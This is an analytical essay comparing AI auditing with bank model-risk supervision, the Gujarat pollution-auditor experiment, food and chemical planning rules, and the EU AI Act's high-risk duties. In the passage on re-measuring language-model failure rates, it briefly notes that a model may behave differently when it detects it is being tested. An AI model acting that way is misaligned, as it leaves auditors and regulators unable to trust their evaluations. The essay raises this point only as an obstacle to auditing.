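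The interest rates also suggest that banks knew the loans were risky, since they charged an average of 8.8 per cent on loans under approved models and 7.9 per cent on the others. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of defaults.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in American data without relying on defaults. They studied large loans that several banks had made jointly. Their sample covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they compared a bank's estimate of the borrower's default risk with the median estimate of the banks that shared the loan. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and the gap between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could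 reach one percentage point. For a typical loan, a gap that large could mean a one-third change in the assets on which regulators base the capital requirement.

Plosser and Santos offer evidence against the explanation that banks with little capital reported lower risk simply because they were more optimistic and lent freely. They found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself at different times. It was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement. The low-capital banks' reported estimates also did less to explain the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the banks may have left out some of what they knew.

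The two papers differ on which loans' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the greatest understatement among the safest borrowers, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks understated risk more for riskier borrowers, where it takes a larger cut to save the same amount. Both papers explain their result by the shape of the same capital formula, so the formula alone is poor evidence of motive. Their shared finding that the banks most in need of a low estimate reported lower ones is more persuasive.

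### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. Bruno Iksil, a trader in the bank's chief investment office, had built up the position. Other traders called him the "London Whale" because his bets were large enough to move the market.

The office measured its potential losses by value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a given period, barring unusually bad luck. A one-day value at risk of $100 million at the 95 per cent level means that the bank expects to lose more than that on one trading day in 20. In January 2012, nine months after supervisors issued SR 11-7, the office began using a new model, approved by a committee, whose estimates were too low. The bank's own task force later found that staff ran the calculations on spreadsheets,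 which internal reviewers described as "error prone", and that the bank had never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations.

JPMorgan's task force blamed operational errors in the model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. The bank had abandoned the model change by May 2012. By April 2013 it was using at least its fourth model for the portfolio since the start of 2012, according to a news story reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

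The bank had a formal review process, but it lacked much of what SR 11-7 meant by effective challenge. Some of the office's risk managers didn't feel independent enough to question its practices. Its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the position.

Outside supervision also failed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's team monitoring JPMorgan had noticed risks in the chief investment office's trading years earlier. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) found that the team planned examinations of the office in 2008 and 2010, and that another Federal Reserve team recommended one in 2009, but none took place. The New York team had too few staff and too many other priorities, and it lost much of its knowledge of the office in a 2011 reorganisation. It also didn't discuss the planned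 examinations with the OCC, which might have done them.

The inspector general could not say whether the examinations would have uncovered the weaknesses. The losses never threatened JPMorgan's solvency, and the bank still earned $21.3 billion that year. We also can't infer from one failure how many bad models validators stop, since a model that a bank fixes before using it does not make the news. To measure that, researchers would need to compare faults in models that validators had reviewed with faults in similar unreviewed models.

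### What carries over to AI

Much of the routine would work for other AI systems. A hospital can list its tools, decide which matter most and have someone other than the buyer test them. Banks often can't see the code of the models they buy, and the 2026 guidance suggests that they monitor a vendor's model by comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. A hospital does the same when it counts how often its ranking tool misplaces patients with sepsis.

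Plosser and Santos's method could help where outcomes take years to appear. Several hiring tools could score the same applicants, or several auditors could examine the same tool, and a regulator could look into any that were consistently lenient. Agreement wouldn't prove the scores were right. Plosser and Santos warn that banks compared in this way might start reporting what they expect other banks to report.

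The main obstacle is that many AI harms have no equivalent of a default. Even in credit scoring, back-tests measure only part of the harm. Suppose a model puts the default risk of recent immigrants at 10 per cent when it is really 3 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 5 per cent. The bank never lends to them, so it never learns that most of them would have repaid, and its back-tests on the customers it accepted could still be perfect. New York's bias audits have the opposite gap, because they count who was selected but not how well those people did afterwards. A bank could find its mistake by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, at the risk of losing some money.

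Banks also lose money when they lend to people who can't repay, so they have a reason to want accurate models. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant rarely finds out, and the software's vendor loses nothing. If a financial interest in accuracy didn't stop German banks from understating risk, regulators have less reason to rely on self-assessment where that interest is missing.

Few companies outside banking have government examiners who follow them from year to year and can demand confidential records. Anthropic's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies comes closer to this arrangement than a yearly audit would, but those evaluators would not have a bank supervisor's legal powers. They would also need enough staff to follow up on what they noticed, which the New York team at JPMorgan did not have.

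## A randomised experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat

When X replaced its auditor, the negative conclusions on its risk duties disappeared, but we don't know how much X's freedom to choose its auditor contributed. Testing whether clients' control over auditors distorts audits requires removing that control from some companies and leaving it with others. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did this with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists changed the terms on which auditors checked about half of a group of factories, then measured the accuracy of the audits and the factories' pollution.

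### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat has required pollution audits since 1996, when its High Court created the scheme because government inspections were failing. A factory with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor reported to the factory and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

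The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could check the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported. The board's staff considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them, but lost the case.

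### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery assigned 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 stayed under the old rules.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit, from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced back-checks of a random fifth of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings would be checked.

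In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. To combine pollutants measured in different units, the researchers scored each one as

(auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

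and averaged the scores. Take biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen wastewater uses up in a river. Its standard deviation was about 203 milligrams per litre, so an auditor who reported 28 where the back-check found 231 would score (28 − 231)/203 = −1.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the old rules, without warning their auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at 408 of the 473 factories.

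### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit, but back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of factories just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), but back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range.

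Honest readings could also bunch below a limit if factories cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit near what most factories already emitted. But then the back-checks would have bunched there too. Back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a figure slightly under the limit than to take a measurement, even when a measurement would have made the client look better.

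| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new rules removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance, though auditors still reported too many factories as just below the limit.

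Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The auditors themselves therefore changed what they reported, so lenient firms taking over the market cannot explain this difference. Duflo and colleagues repeated the comparison using only readings with a matching back-check. They again estimated that reporting was more honest under the new rules, but had too few readings to rule out chance.

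### How much each change contributed

The lottery assigned the new rules as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The sample of 473 factories was too small to test each rule separately and get a useful answer.

There is some evidence that the bonus made auditors more accurate. Under the new rules, the pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Reports under the old rules showed no such jump. Attributing the jump to the bonus assumes that nothing else changed for only one group when the bonus began. There is weaker evidence that back-checks mattered on their own, since auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a surprise back-check.

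Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have worked. The researchers estimated that taking the measurements cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average. An auditor whom nobody checked would have made more money by taking the higher fee and still skipping the measurements. Back-checks alone would also have been weak, because an auditor who wanted factories to hire it again would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. The experiment therefore shows that auditors' findings depend on who hires, pays and checks them, but not that a central pool would be enough on its own.

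### Which factories cut their pollution

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Water pollutants were 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the 0.05 reduction for air pollutants could easily have been chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28 per cent fall in "air and water pollutants", which obscures how little evidence there is that air pollution was lower.

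The size of the fall is also uncertain because a few factories under the old rules had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They prefer the larger figure because those factories had long records of violations and other high readings.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The rise was small because the reductions came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of factories. For biochemical oxygen demand, a cut of 0.3 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre. A factory at the back-check average of 191 could make that cut and still be at 130, more than four times the limit of 30. This would make the river cleaner without changing the number of compliant factories.

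The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories responded. When its inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. The threats were credible, since about a tenth of the factories had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the experiment. An honest audit was therefore much more likely to bring severe penalties for a factory far over the limit than for one slightly over it. The researchers didn't vary the penalties, so the evidence for this explanation is that the factories facing severe penalties were also the ones that cleaned up. Still, it is hard to see why a factory would pay for cleaner wastewater if the regulator ignored honest reports.

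Factories were also no more likely to submit an audit under the new rules. About 30 per cent of factories in each group filed none in a given year, some because they disputed that they had to. The researchers suspect that especially dirty factories under the old rules did not file.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new rules at $1,300 per factory, including auditing and pollution equipment, and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They call these numbers far from definitive, partly because the estimate of harm from pollution may not apply to Gujarat.

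### Why extra inspections achieved little

At the same time, the same team tested whether sending more of the regulator's own inspectors, which might be a simpler remedy than reforming audits, would raise compliance. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories and required the board to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

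The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. Duflo and colleagues found that when the board chose which factories to inspect, half of them got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. If five factories in 100 are dirty enough for the board to shut them, 20 random inspections will reach one of the five on average, and the other 19 will lead to a letter or nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a factory about half as much as one in the comparison group, because fewer of the visits went to extreme polluters. Their later simulations suggest that inspections chosen by the board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

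Assigning auditors by lottery helped because factories could no longer choose their own. Choosing which factories to inspect by lottery, however, made no use of what the inspectors knew. Random inspections can be useful, as workplace safety inspections in California show, but they achieve little where only a few extreme offenders face serious penalties. The researchers also found that the board had poor information on pollution, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Truthful audits could supply some of the missing information and help the board decide where to send its inspectors.

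### What Gujarat did afterwards

In January 2015, Gujarat issued a new audit scheme that cited the experiment. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the research, the scheme included random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 the board's software has picked the auditor, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Factories pay a fixed price. Neither organisation mentions an accuracy bonus among the changes Gujarat adopted.

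The new scheme applied across the state, which left no group under the old rules for comparison. The best later evidence is discouraging. It comes from a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India (CAG), who audits government bodies. The chapter *Other important issues* reviews 26 factory audits from 2017 to 2019. Pollution readings in the audits didn't match those from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six audits estimated a plant's total air pollution, and five of those estimates were wrong. The board had not challenged the auditors about the missing figures, and the public could not read the reports.

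CAG doesn't say whether the auditors' readings were too low, and honest readings from different days can differ. Its sample also included power stations and refineries, which are unlike the small and medium-sized factories in the experiment. But the board was clearly struggling to follow up. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, the number of permits it had granted under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the number of samples it analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the effects might fade, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

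Other governments have copied parts of the design. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, assign auditors at random and forbid them to audit projects in which they have an interest. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report normally prevails. Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a New Delhi research group, warned in Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that audits could become "just another compliance formality" unless the public can see the results. In June 2026 the environment minister was promoting the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

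### How far the results apply to AI

Gujarat's back-checks worked because a second person could repeat the auditor's measurements. New York's impact ratios are even easier to check, since the same hiring records always give the same ratio, while pollution can change between visits. However, a back-checker who only repeated the arithmetic would miss records the employer had withheld. The engineering colleges took their own samples, and a back-checker of hiring software would similarly need to get the records directly from the employer's or vendor's systems.

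Failure rates of language models are harder to re-measure. The back-checker needs the same version of the model, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Two measurements may also differ by chance. If an auditor reports 10 failures in 1,000 runs and a back-checker finds 20, the difference is slightly too small to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Nobody can re-measure a judgement, such as whether a video platform has done enough to protect teenagers.

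Gujarat also had a numerical limit for each pollutant. Without one, a regulator can still check whether an auditor's figures are accurate, but can't tell which factories or companies have failed. A limit also helps the regulator spot some cheating. If New York required a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 and a large share of published ratios then fell between 0.80 and 0.85, the city would know which audits to recheck first.

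The experiment needed hundreds of similar factories. New York may have enough employers using hiring software to repeat it, once the city has identified them. The EU has only a couple of dozen audited platforms, and there are even fewer frontier developers. A regulator could assign auditors to these companies and recheck a sample of the tests within each audit, but there are too few companies for a randomised experiment to show whether this reduced harm.

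Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, more firms volunteered than the researchers could use, and all of them took the same standard measurements. Three accounting firms did most of the first platform audits, so a lottery among them would often pick one that already works for the platform. AI auditors also need time to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they must learn a client's business, as financial auditors do. They add that auditors with few competitors may have more reputation to protect, although recent American history suggests that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

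Even with enough auditors, the Gujarat rules would address only part of the problem in AI auditing. They gave auditors a reason to take measurements they already knew how to take and to report them truthfully. They would not help an honest auditor who cannot reliably detect a model's dormant abilities or get the necessary access from the developer.

Honest reports also need a regulator that acts on them. New York's law doesn't require an employer to do anything after a bad result, so an honest auditor there would give the employer far less reason to change than Gujarat's dirtiest factories had.

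## Required risk planning in chemical plants and food processing

Gujarat had set a limit for each pollutant and could measure whether a factory met it. For many hazards, a government can't set a sensible limit or can't check whether firms meet it, so some laws instead rely on management-based regulation. The banking guidance and most AI risk-management duties take the same approach. Researchers have studied how it affects toxic pollution and food poisoning, where harm is easier to count than in AI.

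### When governments ask for plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or methods, such as a particular filter for a chimney. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as keeping the chimney's pollution below a limit. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage. The government sets criteria for the plan but lets the company choose the measures.

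Coglianese and Lazer expect performance-based rules to work well when the government can measure harm cheaply, because each company can then find the least expensive way to meet the target. Technology-based rules suit industries in which companies work in similar ways and change slowly, because one good method can work for all of them. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when harm is hard to measure and companies differ. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food other than meat, noted that no two fruit juice producers used the same ingredients or technique, or worked in identical buildings. A plant's own staff also usually know its weak points better than a visiting inspector does.

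In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this argument to AI, which they consider too varied and fast-changing for fixed rules alone. For example, banning race as an input won't stop a model from learning to discriminate by postcode. They count the EU AI Act's risk-management duty as management-based regulation. But they accept performance tests for some narrow tools, so an AI braking system should have to pass the same test as any other car's brakes.

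The conditions that favour management-based rules also make them hard to enforce, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. A regulator that can't measure the harm and doesn't know which methods would prevent it will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

### Plans to use fewer toxic chemicals

Massachusetts passed a planning law, the Toxics Use Reduction Act, in 1989. Residents of Woburn had blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases, and by the late 1980s campaigners seemed likely to win bans on many chemicals. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that industry negotiated the law to avoid those bans.

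The Act requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace how the chemicals move through the plant, look for ways to use less of them, and report to the state. A planner authorised by the state must certify each plan. The public can't read the plans, and companies don't have to carry them out.

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare those covered by these laws with those elsewhere. She found that the covered plants had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to reduce waste at the source, for example by switching to a less toxic solvent.

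Her comparison is better evidence than Massachusetts's own figures. The state credited the law, at least in part, with a 41 per cent fall in companies' use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an 87 per cent fall in emissions. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without comparable laws cut emissions faster than the national average.

Bennear could not assign the laws randomly, however, and the states that passed them may have differed from the rest in other ways. In Massachusetts, anger over Woburn and the threat of bans might have led plants to cut their use of toxic chemicals even without a requirement to write a plan.

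The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a plant that uses 10,500 pounds releases 2,000 of them. If it cuts its use to 9,500 pounds and its releases fall in proportion, it still releases about 1,800 pounds, but it no longer has to report them, so the official figure falls to zero.

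*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, Stavins and Miller's progress report on the project that produced Bennear's paper, estimates that this effect could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts's releases. Comparing states removes some of the error, because plants in every state can drop below a threshold. But a planning law may give plants an extra reason to drop below it if doing so frees them from planning as well as reporting.

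Because plants report their own releases, planning could also cause errors in the opposite direction by making plants count their chemicals more carefully. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another paper on pollution-prevention plans, argues that better monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

The evidence on chemical accidents is much weaker. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the United States introduced two planning rules, one in 1992 to protect workers and one in 1996 to protect the public. Companies must analyse what could go wrong in each hazardous process, write operating procedures and, unlike in Massachusetts, follow them. The worker-safety rule also requires an audit every three years.

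Coglianese and Lazer report that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997. But this period began five years before the first rule, and the figure includes no comparison with similar plants that the rules did not cover.

### Hazard controls in food

American meat inspectors traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff", which can't detect bacteria. In 1996, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. The FDA imposed similar rules on seafood and juice. An invented plant that cooks beef burgers might apply the system as follows:

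| Step | What the burger plant does |
|---|---|
| Find the hazards | Staff note that Salmonella in raw beef can survive if the middle of a burger stays too cool |
| Choose the critical control points | They choose the oven, the last stage at which the plant can kill the bacteria |
| Set limits | The centre of each burger must reach 71°C |
| Monitor | A worker measures a burger every 15 minutes and writes down the temperature |
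| Correct | After a reading of 66°C, staff hold back everything cooked since the last good reading, repair the oven, and recook or destroy the batch |
| Verify | A supervisor checks the thermometer every week and sends samples to a laboratory |

Testing the finished burgers can't replace these steps. A laboratory can test only a few samples, and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

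After the meat and poultry rule took effect, the USDA found Salmonella about 10 to 60 per cent less often, depending on the product. National surveillance also showed a 23 per cent fall in illness from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer, who report both results, caution that these are simple before-and-after comparisons. The illness figures also include cases caused by foods the rule didn't cover.

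Even if the new rules made meat safer, the plans may not explain all of the improvement. The USDA introduced limits on Salmonella and E. coli at the same time, and plants may have improved because they expected the department to test their meat. Many of the plans were also poor. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, less than 1 per cent of those it inspected, and found significant violations of the HACCP rules at 44. At 42 of them, the hazard analysis, which is the first step, was incomplete. A plant can still benefit from controlling the hazards it did identify, but these reviews make it harder to attribute the whole fall in Salmonella to planning.

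The evidence on juice is stronger because it includes a comparison group. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They compared the change in juice-linked illnesses with the change in a group that the rule did not affect, and estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

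The assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend is hard to meet for food poisoning, because one contaminated batch can make hundreds of people ill. A few large juice outbreaks shortly before the rule could make it look more effective than it was.

Seafood has the least encouraging results. The FDA found that processors' sanitary practices improved, but most processors' plans still broke the HACCP rule three years after it took effect. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account from a free-market research group, argues that the approach couldn't work for seafood eaten raw, because no processing step reliably removes the contamination. It reports that illnesses from oysters had almost doubled by 2011.

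Warmer water or better reporting could also have caused the rise in oyster illnesses, so without a comparison group the rise doesn't prove that the rule failed. But failure is plausible, because a plan can't control a hazard that the company has no way to remove. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they publish a model's parameters, because they can't later correct the copies that other people have downloaded.

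### Random safety inspections in California

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied the effects of outside inspections on California firms in industries with high injury rates. The safety regulator had chosen some of these firms for inspection at random. The researchers compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms between 1996 and 2006, using workers' compensation claims to count injuries.

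After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5 per cent on average compared with the other group, and the total cost of claims fell by 26 per cent. The average cost of an injury therefore fell by about 18 per cent (0.74/0.905 = 0.82). Inspections may have prevented more of the serious injuries than the minor ones, although a few very expensive claims can greatly change the total. The researchers found no effect on firms' sales, employment, credit ratings or survival.

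Levine (2012) told Congress that his team had analysed the inspections much as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the study, is more cautious and rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. The regulator had selected firms at random from a list that the researchers didn't have, so they couldn't identify the firms that weren't selected. Instead, they built a comparison group by matching firms on features such as industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited, so the comparison group may include firms that the regulator had picked but never inspected.

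The review still concludes that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement. Injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections, and which firms the inspectors visited had depended largely on chance. The studies of planning laws lack the advantage of chance selection, because legislators and regulators deliberately chose which states and foods the laws covered.

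These studies do not show that inspections work better than plans. They measured different harms, using injury claims, pounds of chemicals and cases of food poisoning, and none compared a planning duty with an inspection programme in the same industry. The two also often go together, since inspectors enforce many planning duties. A more useful experiment would require every company in an industry to plan and inspect a randomly chosen group of them.

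### Whether plans change what companies do

The main objection to planning duties is that companies can write a plan and otherwise carry on as before. Coglianese and Crum warn that organisations may "go through the motions". A company has little to gain from recording a hazard that would be expensive to fix and inspectors are unlikely to notice. Coglianese and Lazer cite a critic of HACCP who argued that companies had little reason not to falsify their records, especially where the law didn't protect whistleblowers.

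Some evidence for the objection comes from environmental management systems, the internal routines companies use to set environmental goals and check their progress. Coglianese and Nash describe a study of British facilities, which found that those with such systems were better at keeping records and training workers but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions than similar facilities without them. Another study found no environmental benefit from them at car assembly plants.

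Coglianese and Nash nevertheless conclude that most of the evidence links these systems to better environmental performance. Much of that evidence comes from companies that chose to adopt the systems, which makes the cause hard to establish. For example, the wood products company Louisiana-Pacific introduced its system after the US Environmental Protection Agency sued it over illegal air pollution. The lawsuit might have led the company to pollute less even without the system.

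Supporters of planning duties reply that companies often miss improvements that would save them money, because looking for them is expensive. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a company that sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so if planning costs $150,000, the company won't plan voluntarily. If the law requires the company to plan and it finds the saving, it will probably make the change without being ordered to. The public benefits if the change also reduces pollution.

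Massachusetts based its law on this reasoning. In one survey, about 80 per cent of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified through planning, although the law didn't require them to. Plants may have exaggerated, and they might have done some of the projects anyway. But the answers fit Bennear's finding that plants under planning laws did more to reduce waste at its source. If planning works mainly by revealing savings, its benefits may shrink over time, because companies are likely to make the easiest changes first.

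This reply doesn't cover improvements that help the public but cost the company money. Suppose planning also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a safety measure that the regulator would force the company to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected result of planning is now

0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

before the company has paid for the planning itself. A company that would have planned voluntarily now has a reason not to, and one that must plan has a reason not to look very hard. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common situation is one in which companies lack enough incentive either to plan properly or to carry out what they find. A regulator then has to check both the quality of the plan and whether the company follows it.

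American food regulators had trouble checking companies' risk plans. USDA inspectors were present at every meat and poultry plant but could judge only whether workers followed the plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the department's two largest inspection offices said it could take up to five more years to review all the plans. The FDA visited seafood processors once a year and usually examined one product line. During about half of the visits, that line wasn't running, so inspectors had to rely on the company's records.

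A yearly visit may be enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator, but not that workers clean the equipment every day. Similarly, an auditor can easily confirm that an AI company has built a monitoring system, but needs to check much more often to know whether anyone acts on its warnings.

Coglianese and Crum conclude that duties to plan for AI risks will need audits by regulators or other outsiders. They suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more night-time testing of the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. To do so, the reviewer would have had to notice that a test was missing from the company's plan, which is much harder than checking that staff completed the tests in the plan.

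## The European Union's duties for high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to plan for the risks of AI systems in fields from lending to border control. As under the EU's older laws on toys and lifts, the provider must show that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements (a procedure called conformity assessment), sign a declaration and attach the CE mark before selling it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, providers assess their own systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

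### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. One concerns products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. In a lift, for example, software that decides whether the doors can safely close is a safety component, but software that only predicts which floors will be busy is not. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

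Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to some Annex I products, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU has to write similar requirements into each sector's own rules. The July amendment moved machinery into this group, and the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The other way is through Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Essential services include emergency patient triage, so the hospital's ranking tool is covered. They also include scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies, so the German banks' models for large corporate loans would not be high-risk.

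Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A bank that uses a general chatbot to score loan applicants changes the chatbot's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer must then give the bank documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. Developers can easily add this prohibition to their terms, and a bank that ignores it would have to assess a model it knows little about.

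### The exemption

A provider can claim that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also meet one of four conditions, which a bank's software could satisfy in these ways:

| Condition in Article 6 | Example in a bank |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | It sorts loan applications by language |
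| It improves the result of work a person has finished | It corrects the grammar in a loan officer's report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result | It flags an officer whose refusals have suddenly doubled |
| It prepares for an assessment | It converts scanned payslips into text |

A provider can never claim the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their health or finances. A tool that scores individual loan applicants does this, so it can't be exempt.

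Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must write down their reasoning before the sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Commission originally proposed dropping the registration. The final amendment kept it, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. But under the amendment, the entry no longer includes the countries where the provider sells the system or a summary of why it isn't high-risk. The public can therefore see which condition a provider relies on, but not its argument. This is still an improvement on New York, where outsiders can't tell which employers have decided that the law doesn't apply to them.

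The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to explain the classification rules with practical examples. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to Finn, of the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats connected systems as a whole, which would stop a provider from dividing a scoring tool into several harmless-looking "preparatory" parts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means.

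### Article 9 applied to a loan-scoring tool

Article 9 requires a risk-management programme throughout a high-risk system's life. Suppose a software company sells banks a tool that scores individuals who apply for loans of up to €20,000 (an invented figure).

The company first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when banks use the tool as intended. The relevant risks here are to applicants, whereas the American banking guidance of 2026 defines model risk by financial consequences. The company's staff notice that the tool gives lower scores to people with a gap in their earnings, many of whom are women who took parental leave. The tool might therefore discriminate against women without using sex as an input.

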